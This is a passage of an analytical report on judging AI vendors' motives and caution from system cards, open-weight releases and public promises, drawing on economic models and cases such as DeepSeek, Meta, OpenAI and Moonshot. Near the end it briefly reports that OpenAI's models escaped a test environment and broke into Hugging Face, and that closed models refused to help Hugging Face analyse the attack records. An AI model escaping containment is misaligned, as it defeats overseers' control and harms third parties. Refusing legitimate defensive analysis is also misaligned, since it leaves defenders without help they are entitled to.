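For their case study of language models, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared two releases of closed models. OpenAI published a long "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. They thought that researchers had received the card well, but that it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as an inconspicuous research preview, and the model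 behind it was already in use elsewhere, but its success set off a rush among competitors.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. "Decoding Intentions" classes this as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited, and concludes that the delay made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

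The comparison shows why outsiders should judge a document together with the vendor's other conduct. But the evidence about Anthropic is less clear than "Decoding Intentions" suggests, because outsiders couldn't see how much revenue the company had lost or whether Claude would have been ready to sell sooner. Toner was also in an unusual position because she sat on OpenAI's board. Axios (2023) cited media reports that the paper was a source of tension between the board and Sam Altman, the chief executive, whom the board dismissed and the company soon reinstated.

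Anthropic made a similar choice in April 2026, when it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that defenders could prepare first. An outsider would again want to know how much income Anthropic gave up and how much standing it gained with those partners.

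Comparisons across countries are even harder. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* cautions that companies may weigh costs differently from governments and foreign competitors. Public criticism might worry a vendor that sells to American hospitals but hardly matter to one that sells mainly in China.

### What a signal goes with in practice

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock approaches the problem from evolutionary game theory, which studies how habits of communication spread. The paper starts with a simple game in which one player sees a coin land and sends one of two messages that have no meaning yet, and the other guesses heads or tails. If both gain from correct guesses, they will eventually settle on which message goes with which side, and either pairing works equally well. A message comes to mean "heads" because players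 send it when the coin lands heads.

On this account, "responsible AI" means whatever the companies that use the term reliably go on to do. Rosenstock argues that a statement of ethical commitment signals ethical intent only if it goes with ethical behaviour in practice. The employees who write a set of principles may be honest about their own aims, yet outsiders may learn nothing from the document about what the company will do. Rosenstock also holds that nobody can detect intentions. Even if that is true, the likelihood ratio can be applied to predictions about behaviour, such as whether a vendor will hold back a model that fails a test.

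Outsiders can also learn from anything a vendor visibly does or leaves out, even when the vendor didn't mean to signal anything. If Tallis publishes twelve test results for one model and eleven for the next, the missing one may be more informative than the other eleven. Such evidence is valuable because the vendor didn't produce it to persuade anyone, but it is also easy to misread, since somebody at Tallis might just have run out of time.

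Rosenstock also warns that when people reward a signal that a company can send without the behaviour behind it, other companies imitate the signal and it loses its meaning. Suppose that 40% of sincere vendors and 5% of insincere ones publish the results of outside safety tests, a likelihood ratio of 8. A government then announces that it will buy only from vendors that publish them, and the shares rise to 95% and 80%. The ratio falls to about 1.2. The public may still be better off if the tests are thorough, because more models get tested. But publication now does little to help outsiders tell sincere vendors from insincere ones, and some vendors will look for an undemanding tester.

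Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is fast, because a slow one couldn't do it. Bright colours are a less reliable signal, because a harmless frog can have the same ones as a poisonous frog. For an open-weight vendor, a result that strangers can reproduce on the published weights is harder to fake than a "safety tested" badge.

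### Is giving away the weights a costly signal?

Releasing weights looks like a sacrifice because the vendor gives up the income it could have earned by licensing the model exclusively, and it can't undo the release. The money spent on training isn't part of the sacrifice, because the vendor had already spent it and would have spent it on a closed model too.

The release is good evidence on one narrow question, whether the vendor will cut people off from the model. Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for an act that makes it difficult or impossible for the actor to do what others fear. Publishing weights under a permissive licence comes close to such a guarantee. A customer who has lost access to a closed model may value this a great deal, whatever the vendor's reasons.

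Releasing the weights is much weaker evidence of good values. A costly signal has to deter insincere vendors, but a self-interested vendor may expect to earn more from a release, for instance by renting out servers, than it loses in licence fees. Such a vendor would release the weights even if nobody admired it for doing so, so the lost fees don't distinguish it from a vendor with good values.

Because a release is irreversible, it may even be evidence that the vendor is not cautious. If strangers use the model to commit crimes, most of the harm falls on other people. A careful vendor takes that harm into account and hesitates, so a vendor that ignores it may be more likely to release the model. The release could therefore have a likelihood ratio below 1 for caution, even if it slightly favours the view that the vendor believes in open access.

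An outsider learns more about a vendor's intent when the vendor acts against its own commercial interest. Thinking Machines' plan to release the weights of Inkling 2 Small after outside tests illustrates this. If the tests went well and the company released the weights, outsiders would learn little, because a careless company would do the same. Postponing the release after a bad result would be far better evidence of caution, since the company would have to disappoint customers and explain itself in public.

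## Why releasing weights says little about motive

Developers with different aims publish weights. A company that sells cloud computing and a public library that answers to taxpayers can put the same kind of file on Hugging Face under the same licence. To infer motive from a release, an outsider has to compare how likely each kind of developer was to make it. Those likelihoods are usually too similar for the release to be strong evidence of motive.

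### Commercial reasons to give a model away

A vendor can give away a model and charge for the computers that run it. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, chairman Joe Tsai says that Qwen is open and that the company earns money when people train and run models on its cloud. According to the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, Alibaba gets most of its AI-related cloud revenue from renting out processors, though it now wants to sell more access to proprietary models. Open releases also help Alibaba find customers. Fortune (2026) describes a cycle in which developers adopt Qwen and build variants that attract more users. It also reports that Alibaba offers the models to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa through its cloud.

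Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits from every additional model that needs them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out. *Open-Source Speed Demon* explains that Chinese open models run increasingly well on other companies' chips, which could draw developers away from Nvidia, and that Nvidia's Nemotron models give them a reason to stay. So even Nvidia's unusually extensive disclosure is consistent with a plan to sell hardware.

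Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, reports that Thinking Machines isn't trying to make money from its model Inkling. The company's revenue comes from Tinker, a fine-tuning service it sells to customers such as the hedge fund Bridgewater.

Free models can also force rivals to lower their prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) cites two studies that found open-weight models available for 70 to 90% less than equally capable closed ones. Axios notes that such competition could reduce profit margins at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't name a vendor that intends this, and few would admit to it. Meta at least had little to lose, since it earns most of its money from advertising. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting to build generative AI into all its products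 and expecting no large revenue from Llama in the near term. These remarks show that Meta could afford to undercut its rivals, but they don't show that it intended to.

Some organisations release weights to attract staff. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people from 14 open-model projects about their reasons for openness. A member of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute, said that openness helps it recruit top researchers who might otherwise prefer a company. An interviewee at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said that if a firm keeps its model private, nobody will know how good it is.

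Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how a company can use a release to catch up. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, but it still planned to publish the weights within a week. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that other companies can then run the model on their own hardware and spread it further than Moonshot could. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. Chan thinks American limits on chip exports make this strategy more attractive to Chinese laboratories, though they don't fully explain it.

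### Reasons other than profit

Many researchers publish models because they expect science to be reproducible. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, began by trying to recreate OpenAI's GPT models in the open. One of its members told interviewers that the group, unlike a company, doesn't need to make others depend on it. Openness can benefit such groups too. A researcher at Ai2 said outsiders had used its published data to trace strange failures to particular fragments of text, and that their findings helped Ai2 build better models.

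Other developers want to spread power. AI Singapore, which develops the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, regards its work as public infrastructure and wants to keep any single company or country from collecting all the benefits of AI. It says its models are about 70% complete so that local organisations can finish them for their own needs.

Governments also have reasons to support open weights. Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, led the project behind Teuken-7B, a model for all 24 official languages of the European Union, and used 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time to train it. The institute's interviewee said that taxpayers should get something back. He also argued that Europe has no AI companies as large as those in the United States or China, so it needs many smaller ones to build on shared models. In China, President Xi Jinping has called for "open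 source, collaboration and sharing" in AI. State of AI's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* notes that America's AI Action Plan also treats open models as strategic. A company in either country might therefore release weights partly to please its government.

These reasons overlap within a single organisation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, promised in one sentence to make Qwen the "operating system of the AI era" and to empower developers around the world (Alibaba, 2025). Wu may be sincere about both aims, which are compatible because a company that rents out computers benefits when developers everywhere build on its models.

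Joint public statements do not distinguish the motives either. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir signed an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) published in July, arguing that open weights strengthen competition, which keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that capable open models are harder to control because nobody can recall them. His position protects Anthropic's income, just as the letter protects Nvidia's, so a company's motive is as unclear when it keeps weights closed as when it releases them.

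Critics call some of these claims "open washing", meaning that a company uses the language of open source to look ethical without disclosing what the term requires. In *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, Foster (2025) offers a less accusatory explanation, "strategic market openness", in which leading firms open their models as part of their competition for technological leadership. On this view, openness is a lasting feature of the industry, and other firms may learn from the models regardless of the vendor's intent.

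### What earlier releases show

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, studied 86 models with scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25 points out of 100. Habibi calculated each model's lead over the best open model available when it came out, then estimated how the chance of an open release varied with that lead.

A lead of 10 points was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the model. After Habibi accounted for the lead, the model's own score made almost no difference. If developers kept models closed mainly because capable models are dangerous, one might expect the score to matter more. This is weak evidence, however, because a test of general knowledge is a poor measure of danger and 86 models are a small sample.

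For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to open a model than other organisations, but Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other companies with a similar lead. The two effects roughly cancel, so by this estimate the three companies opened their models about as often as non-profits did. The margin of error is wide (the 21 points could plausibly be 3 to 39), but the result makes it hard to treat openness as a sign of public spirit.

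Björkegren's figures for 47 major releases between late 2022 and 2025 fit the same pattern. The 23 open models tended to be further behind the best model at the time than the 24 closed ones. Neither study shows that a lead causes a company to close its model. Vendors that prefer openness may have less money for training, which would produce the same correlation even if no vendor considered its lead when deciding whether to release weights.

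### Faster growth or immediate income

Habibi explains the pattern with a model of a profit-seeking company that owns a better language model than the best free one. It has two options:

- **Keep the model closed.** The company sells access and earns money at once. Only its own work improves the model, while outsiders who prefer the free rival improve that instead.
- **Open the model.** The company gives up the income from access, and can't reverse the decision. Everyone's work now improves the model, so the company's own products that use it get better faster.

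When its lead is small, the company gives up little income by releasing the weights, because few customers will pay much for a slightly better model, so it releases them. Above some critical lead, the income from selling access is worth more than outside help, and the company keeps the model closed.

A firm is most likely to open its model when it has a moderate share of all possible applications, because it then gains a lot from outside help. A firm with few products gains little from a faster-improving model and prefers to sell access. A firm that owned nearly all the applications would do most of the improving itself and have little use for outsiders. Habibi argues that even the technology giants have only a moderate share, because language models have so many uses. IBM, which had filed the most patent applications on text generation, covered only a quarter of the technical categories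 in which such patents appeared.

This explanation works only if opening a model brings in outside effort. Habibi tested this with Meta's release of LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, comparing about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub with 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. The researchers' activity rose by an estimated 40 to 140% relative to the programmers'. Habibi is cautious about crediting the release, because the whole field was unusually busy that spring.

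The model also predicts that what a company says about regulation will depend on the size of its lead. A firm with a small lead profits from an active open-source community, but if its lead grows large, it profits from a weak one that competes less with its paid service. So it could fund open-source projects one year and lobby for restrictions the next, with no change in its values. This may help explain why Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI changed course.

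The study has several limitations. It appeared in January 2025, before most of the Chinese releases that now dominate open models. Its "Big Tech" group consists of three American companies, and Habibi warns readers not to take the numbers in the theoretical model literally. That model also includes only one closed competitor, so a company that is ahead of the open models is ahead of everyone. Moonshot's K3 doesn't fit this assumption. By Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat some leading American models and lost to others, so customers could already buy something better and Moonshot had less to lose by releasing K3's weights.

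The company in Habibi's model cares only about profit, so the model can show that profit is enough to explain a release, but not that profit was the reason for it.

### Why profit can make openness fall and then rise

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness as a matter of degree. Their scale runs from good documentation for a closed API to downloadable weights. In their model, revised in November 2026, three companies act over two periods:

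1. An **incumbent** developer sets a fee for using its model and decides how open to make it.
2. A **deployer**, such as a company building a customer-service assistant, pays the fee and spends effort adapting the model. Greater openness makes this cheaper. The more the deployer's customers use the assistant, the more the deployer learns about that particular model.
3. In the second period an **entrant** offers a rival model at a low fee, and the deployer chooses between them.

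Two kinds of knowledge pull the deployer in opposite directions. Its experience with the incumbent's model makes staying cheaper. But whatever the incumbent published earlier, such as tools and technical details, also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open up fully, since neither has a later period to protect. The comparison then reduces to a short condition. The deployer stays if

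**k × Q ≥ η**

where Q is how much the assistant's users used it in the first period, η is how open the incumbent was then, and k is how much the deployer learns from each unit of use.

The incumbent can respond in three ways. The figures below come from applying the paper's formulas to values from one of its illustrations. The deployer earns 5 per unit of use, and the incumbent can charge it either 2.50 or 0.50.

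| Strategy | Strength of learning (k) | First-period fee | First-period openness, as a share of the maximum | Deployer's choice in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.19 | 2.50 | 100% | Entrant |
| Defend | 0.19 to 0.24 | 2.50 | 21%, rising to 28% | Incumbent |
| Dominate | 0.24 to 0.27 | 0.50 | 76%, rising towards 100% | Incumbent |

When the deployer learns little, the incumbent would have to restrict its model severely to keep the customer. It does better with the Harvest strategy, where it opens the model fully, which encourages heavy use. It then charges the high fee while it can and lets the customer leave.

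When learning is somewhat stronger, the customer's future fees become worth protecting. The incumbent switches to **Defend**, keeping the high fee but publishing much less so that the entrant's model stays harder to adapt. As learning strengthens further, the customer's own experience makes it less likely to leave, and the incumbent can publish a little more.

Eventually it becomes profitable for the incumbent to **Dominate**. It cuts the fee, use grows, and the deployer gains so much experience that the incumbent can publish most of what it had held back without losing its customer. Openness has fallen and then risen without any change in anyone's values.

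Openness is high under both the Harvest and Dominate strategies, even though the incumbent expects to lose the customer under Harvest and is working to keep it under Dominate. An outsider who saw only the release couldn't tell which strategy the incumbent was following. Knowing the fee would help, but Xu and colleagues caution that differences in quality, side products or marketing can produce similar patterns.

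### The openness trap

If a government now requires full openness, nothing changes for an incumbent that was harvesting, because it is already fully open. One that was defending has to publish more at the same fee, which makes adaptation cheaper for everybody. This raises total welfare, which Xu and colleagues define as the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users.

A previously dominant incumbent may respond to full openness by giving up on the customer and raising its fee. It had kept the fee low only because it expected to keep the customer, and full openness makes the entrant too attractive for that. Xu and colleagues call the result an **openness trap** when the harm from the higher fee outweighs the gain from easier switching.

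With k at 0.26 in the same illustration, the incumbent would choose 94% openness without any rule. If a rule forces 100% openness, the incumbent raises its fee from 0.50 to 2.50. The deployer then puts 42% less effort into its assistant in the first period and about 4% more in the second, and total welfare falls by about 3%. The trap appears only when k is between roughly 0.257 and 0.267. When learning is weaker, the rule leaves welfare unchanged or improves it. The result suggests that a mandate can backfire, particularly on a vendor that is already nearly open, but not that it usually will.

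The trap also depends on assumptions that may fail. If the deployer can transfer its experience to the entrant's model, the incumbent is less likely to keep the deployer, and the trap can disappear. It can also disappear if published material helps the entrant less than the baseline assumes. The economic model has one deployer, two possible fees and two periods, and the deployer considers only its current profit. Xu and colleagues also assume the rival models are about equally capable, and they leave out safety and the cost of complying with the rule.

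The assumption about the fee is perhaps the weakest one for open weights. In the paper's economic model, the incumbent controls the price of its service even when fully open, and the paper gives the example of Alibaba selling access to Qwen through its own cloud. But once anyone can download the weights, other cloud companies can host the language model and undercut that price. Harvest would then bring in less than the economic model implies.

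### How far one release should move an estimate

Both studies describe companies that release models for profit, and the interviews describe organisations that release them for other reasons. The likelihood ratio measures how well a release distinguishes the companies seeking profit from the organisations with other motives.

In this invented example, 300 of 1,000 vendors are public-spirited and 700 are purely commercial. If their models trail the best available, 90% of the public-spirited vendors release their weights, as do 75% of the commercial ones, which have little income to lose. If their models lead the field, the share that releases falls to 60% among public-spirited vendors, because some worry about misuse, and to 10% among commercial vendors, because they would be giving away their best product.

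| Position of the model | Public-spirited vendors that release | Commercial vendors that release | Share of releases that come from public-spirited vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trails the field | 270 of 300 | 525 of 700 | 34% |
| Leads the field | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 72% |

Before any release, an outsider would give a vendor a 30% chance of being public-spirited. That estimate rises only to 34% if the vendor releases a trailing model, but to 72% if it releases a leading one.

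The second result is sensitive to the assumed release rates. It drops from 72% to 46% if 30% of the commercial vendors would also release a leading model, perhaps because they rent out computers or want to please a government. It also drops to 46% if public-spirited vendors are so worried about misuse that only 20% of them would release. The example also sorts vendors into two kinds, but Alibaba or BAAI may well have several motives at once.

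A release would therefore reveal most about motive if the vendor's model were better than any other customers could buy, open or closed, and the vendor had no cloud, chips or fine-tuning service to sell alongside it. It would reveal even more if the vendor's government were indifferent to the release. No current release comes close to meeting these conditions. OpenAI and Google release the weights of some models but reserve their most capable ones for paid services, and even the strongest open-weight model is still behind the best closed ones. Nearly all of today's open releases belong in the upper row of the table.

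As the example of Tallis showed, knowing a developer's motive isn't enough to establish how it wants its model to behave or what risks it accepts. The SCB 10X interviewee said the company started its Typhoon models because it wanted something "very open and useful to all Thai people", but that doesn't establish how Typhoon was meant to answer questions about the Thai monarchy, which it is illegal to insult. A developer that releases weights to spread power may tolerate more misuse than a purely commercial one, because it considers concentrated power the greater danger.

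## What vendors said and what they did next

An outsider can learn more by comparing a vendor's earlier reasons with what it did when conditions changed than by looking at a single release. A mismatch doesn't prove that the vendor lied. It may have meant what it said before circumstances changed, or it may have been so vague that almost any later conduct would fit.

### Moonshot's dated promise

When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it promised to publish the weights within days, and it published them on 27 July. Anyone could check whether Moonshot kept this promise, because it had named the model and given a time.

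Moonshot had some reasons to hesitate. Some customers it had turned away for lack of computing capacity could now go to other companies that hosted K3. American officials were also accusing it of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. The technology blog Techdirt (2026) thought the accusation was exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly.

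But Moonshot also had a strong reason to keep its promise, since other companies' hardware could spread K3 further than its own. The kept promise is therefore good evidence that Moonshot does what it announces a few days ahead, but very weak evidence of its motives. The promise also covered only K3. Moonshot released another open flagship, K3.1 Pro, in the autumn, but it could keep its next model closed without breaking the promise.

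### DeepSeek before and after investors

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, explained the company's openness in a July 2024 interview with a Chinese business publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". He argued that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because a closed model would give it only a temporary lead and its lasting advantage was its staff. The interviewer asked whether DeepSeek would eventually switch to closed source, as OpenAI and Mistral had. Liang answered, "We will not change to closed source." He added that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money and that money had never been its problem.

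In May 2026 Liang spoke for nearly four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. Yicai, a state-owned business news outlet, obtained a transcript, which 刘 (2026) describes in *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*. In it Liang says that DeepSeek needs openness to fulfill its purpose of doing something useful for humanity, and that openness also helps an AI company succeed commercially. He says DeepSeek's strongest models will very probably stay open.

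According to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek did not respond when Yicai asked it to confirm the transcript, and Bloomberg had not verified it. Liang suspended a second funding round partly because reports of his remarks had frustrated him, which indirectly supports the transcript, although a forgery might have angered him too. Fortune also cites a separate Bloomberg report that he pledged in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models. So he probably made the pledge, but the exact wording is uncertain.

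Each explanation suited its audience. The readers of the 2024 interview included young researchers whom DeepSeek might want to hire, while the investors needed to know how a company that gives away its models could repay them. But the two explanations are compatible, so Liang's change of emphasis is poor evidence of insincerity. Even in 2024, he said that openness earned DeepSeek respect and attracted people, which is a commercial advantage for a company that depends on its staff. He also hoped that other firms would build businesses on its models.

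Liang's commercial case depends on the claim that, although anyone may run DeepSeek's models for free, few companies can run them as cheaply as DeepSeek, so many customers would rather pay for its API. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* argues that DeepSeek's business revenue must come from the API, because the MIT licence entitles DeepSeek to no payment when a company installs a model on its own machines.

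Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek charges less than it could. It sets prices so that a batch of servers pays for itself in about ten months. *半年融资1500亿元，“技术理想主义者”梁文锋，被资本追着跑* (孔, 2026) quotes him as saying that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use almost as much. DeepSeek may be giving up less income than he suggested, because other companies can host the same weights and a doubled price might have sent customers to them.

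On 20 October 2026 DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models across large numbers of processors. According to DeepSeek, one cluster of machines using DeepInfer handles 155 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, a day. Rivals can now copy some of the work that Liang described in May as the obstacle to matching DeepSeek's costs.

The release of DeepInfer is the best evidence in DeepSeek's record that its non-commercial reasons influence its decisions. If DeepSeek had stayed open only because others couldn't run its models cheaply, it would have had good reason to keep DeepInfer private. The evidence isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek may expect widely used software to bring it customers. It may also want to strengthen Chinese chipmakers, since it had published components for Huawei's processors three weeks earlier.

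Liang did change his mind about outside money. Sun (2025) had already wondered in *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* how long Liang could afford his idealism. DeepSeek opened its first outside round in April 2026 and closed it in June with about 51 billion yuan ($7 billion), including about 20 billion from Liang. 虎嗅's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) gives two main causes. Larger companies were offering DeepSeek's leading researchers packages worth tens of millions of yuan or more, and it had no mature share-option scheme to keep them. Moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's had also become expensive, with a single round of training costing more than $500 million. The Information reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also alarmed DeepSeek.

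Circumstances have changed, and Liang had ruled out fundraising only "in the short term". His statements about openness have also become weaker. In 2024 he said that DeepSeek would not turn closed, and in 2026 he called it very probable that the best models would stay open. DeepSeek has so far kept to the 2024 statement. According to ChinaTalk, it has released all its models since R1 under the MIT licence. The 2026 statement is still the better guide to its next release, because it is newer and Liang made it to people with money at stake.

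ChinaTalk also points out that nobody raised the dangers of artificial general intelligence in the four hours, though building it is DeepSeek's ultimate goal. The transcript therefore reveals quite a lot about DeepSeek's motives but almost nothing about the risk it accepts.

### Meta closes a model and opens it again

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published a general case for open-source AI. According to AI Tool Briefing's *Meta Goes Closed-Source*, he argued that openness spreads power, whereas closed models concentrate it.

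On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, but did not release the weights. Only selected partners had API access, which made the model even less open than rivals' paid models, as Fortune (2026) noted. Meta wrote that it hoped to open later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also said the Muse family would include new open-source models.

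Meta returned to open models in August with Glimmer, a series it had distilled from Muse Spark. On 15 October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework.

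The April launch is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's 2024 argument if he meant it as a principle. If open models keep power from concentrating, the argument should apply most strongly to a company's best model. But Meta didn't break its word, because arguing for openness doesn't commit a company to opening every model.

Meta's April statements committed it to even less. They expressed a hope without naming a version or a date, so even a five-year wait would have been consistent with them. Zuckerberg's remark about the Muse family was slightly firmer, but Meta could arguably have satisfied it by opening Glimmer alone. After six months, Meta opened a version of Muse Spark itself, which was more than it had committed to.

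Meta may have returned to openness for several reasons. Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness would give it a political argument for government support. In an essay published with the Glimmer release, Zuckerberg complained that American developers are at a disadvantage to Chinese rivals and asked for policies to reduce it. Habibi's profit-seeking company, which opens its models when it has little income to lose, might have done the same.

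Zuckerberg may well believe that open models spread power, and none of this proves that he was insincere in 2024, but Meta's record shows that this belief alone was not enough to decide a release.

### OpenAI from GPT-2 to the industry letter

OpenAI began with a promise of openness, but in 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI (2024) describes this decision in a comment to NTIA. The company released larger and larger versions, watched for harm, and published the full weights when it saw no significant misuse. It had announced this approach when it withheld the model, so its later conduct matched its stated reason.

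OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 only through an API. It said that selling access would help pay for its research and that an API would let it respond to misuse. Both reasons supported the same decision, so outsiders couldn't tell how much each had mattered. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the financial reason.

The 2024 comment is more useful as a test because OpenAI stated conditions in it. The company wrote that it would not deploy a model it rated "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". It also wrote that developers should test open-weight models by fine-tuning them as a malicious user might.

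Seventeen months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss after running the fine-tuning tests described earlier and concluding that even the modified versions fell short of its High threshold. This followed the approach in its comment, though OpenAI itself set the threshold and judged the result. OpenAI had once objected that nobody could adjust access to an open model that turned out to be harmful, and that problem remains with gpt-oss. But by 2024 it had already said that both open weights and APIs had a place, so the change looks like a revised judgment that OpenAI announced in advance.

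OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 is harder to interpret. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as opposing researchers and startups that wanted broad access. Within days, OpenAI had signed an industry letter in favour of open weights. The letter opposed banning open models, which is consistent with supporting safety checks on them. But signing required little of OpenAI and committed it to nothing, so the signature is weak evidence of what the company believes.

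### What would have broken the promise

One way to test a statement is to ask, before looking at what happened, which later act would have contradicted it.

| Statement | What would have contradicted it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, July 2026: K3's weights will follow within days | No weights by then | Moonshot published them on 27 July |
| Thinking Machines, July 2026: Inkling-Small's weights will follow after testing | A release without tests | The company released them on 30 July, after tests |
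| OpenAI, March 2024: no deployment at High risk without adequate safeguards | Open weights for a model rated High, since users can remove its safeguards | OpenAI rated gpt-oss below High |
| Liang, July 2024: DeepSeek will not turn closed | A main model without public weights | DeepSeek kept releasing weights |
| Meta, April 2026: it hopes to open future versions | Hardly anything | Meta opened Muse Spark 1.2 in October |

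If a vendor gives a release date, outsiders can notice a delay, and if it names the model, it can't substitute a weaker one. A condition for release is more useful for judging caution, because outsiders can see when the vendor should hold back, but only if the vendor also describes the result that would stop the release. Axios reported that Thinking Machines planned to release Inkling-Small "after testing", but that phrase alone doesn't specify what would have counted as a failure.

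Announcing a release date can also work against caution, because the vendor will then find it harder to act on a bad result. The vendor can reduce this problem by announcing at the same time which findings would lead it to cancel the date.

### Statements that carry legal liability

Most of these statements would only embarrass a vendor if they proved false. But a company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, a formal account of its business and risks, and investors may be able to sue over false or misleading claims in it. Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong and begun the process of listing in mainland China. 孔 reports that Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027, and that DeepSeek intends to file a prospectus in Shanghai by the end of 2026.

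Legal liability adds more credibility to a vendor's statements about revenue than to its statements about motive. A vendor has to describe how it earns money, and investors can check this against its accounts. It should also warn them if openness threatens that income. DeepSeek faces this risk because, as 虎嗅 notes, many businesses run its models themselves instead of paying for the API. It would be informative if Liang's account of openness were much less confident in the prospectus than in the leaked transcript.

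An investor would find it far harder to prove that a company did not release its models for the good of humanity. A company can also truthfully promise to stay open when it lists its shares, then change its strategy later. Lawyers know this, so they tend to write "we may" where a founder would say "we will".

A stock market listing also gives a vendor a new reason to talk about openness. On 13 June 2026 Zhipu launched its open model GLM-5.2, one day after the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline. The Next Web reports that Zhipu cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, and that its shares rose 33%. Zhipu had a fair point, because a government can't switch off a copy that a customer already holds, but it also profited from making that point at that moment.

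### The letter of July 2026

By mid-July, members of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and the arrival of K3 made the question urgent. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. PPC Land counts 77 organisations among the early signatories, and the list later grew to about 270.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces a text whose signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers', that outside researchers can find and repair weaknesses in a model they can inspect, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to computing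 power, invest in shared datasets and tests, and avoid premature restrictions.

The signatories sell very different things, and many of them stand to gain:

| Some of the signatories | What they mainly offer | How more open models could help them |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Processors | More models need more chips |
| Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Cloud computing, among other things | Customers rent machines to run the models |
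| Together AI, Fireworks AI | Hosting for open models | They have more models to host |
| Uber, DoorDash, Spotify | Consumer services | They can buy AI more cheaply |
| Google, OpenAI | Mostly closed models | The benefit is less obvious |
| EleutherAI, the Linux Foundation | Non-profit research and software projects | They have more material to work with |

Axios, writing about the letter, remarks that how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. This predicts the positions of chipmakers and cloud companies well, but not those of Google and OpenAI, which compete with open models. Techdirt explains those two differently, saying that their absence from the first list had become the main story. EleutherAI doesn't fit the commercial explanation either, since it had published open models for scientific reasons long before the letter.

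A chipmaker that profits from competition between models can still be right that competition lowers prices. The signatories' best evidence was an incident earlier that month, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the records of the attack with commercial closed models, but they refused for security reasons, so it used an open model that it could run itself. The Next Web identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and reports that it reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

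The incident shows that a defender may need a model it can run under its own control, so this argument for open weights is more than a sales pitch. But one incident can't show that open weights help defenders more than attackers in general.

### Anthropic's refusal

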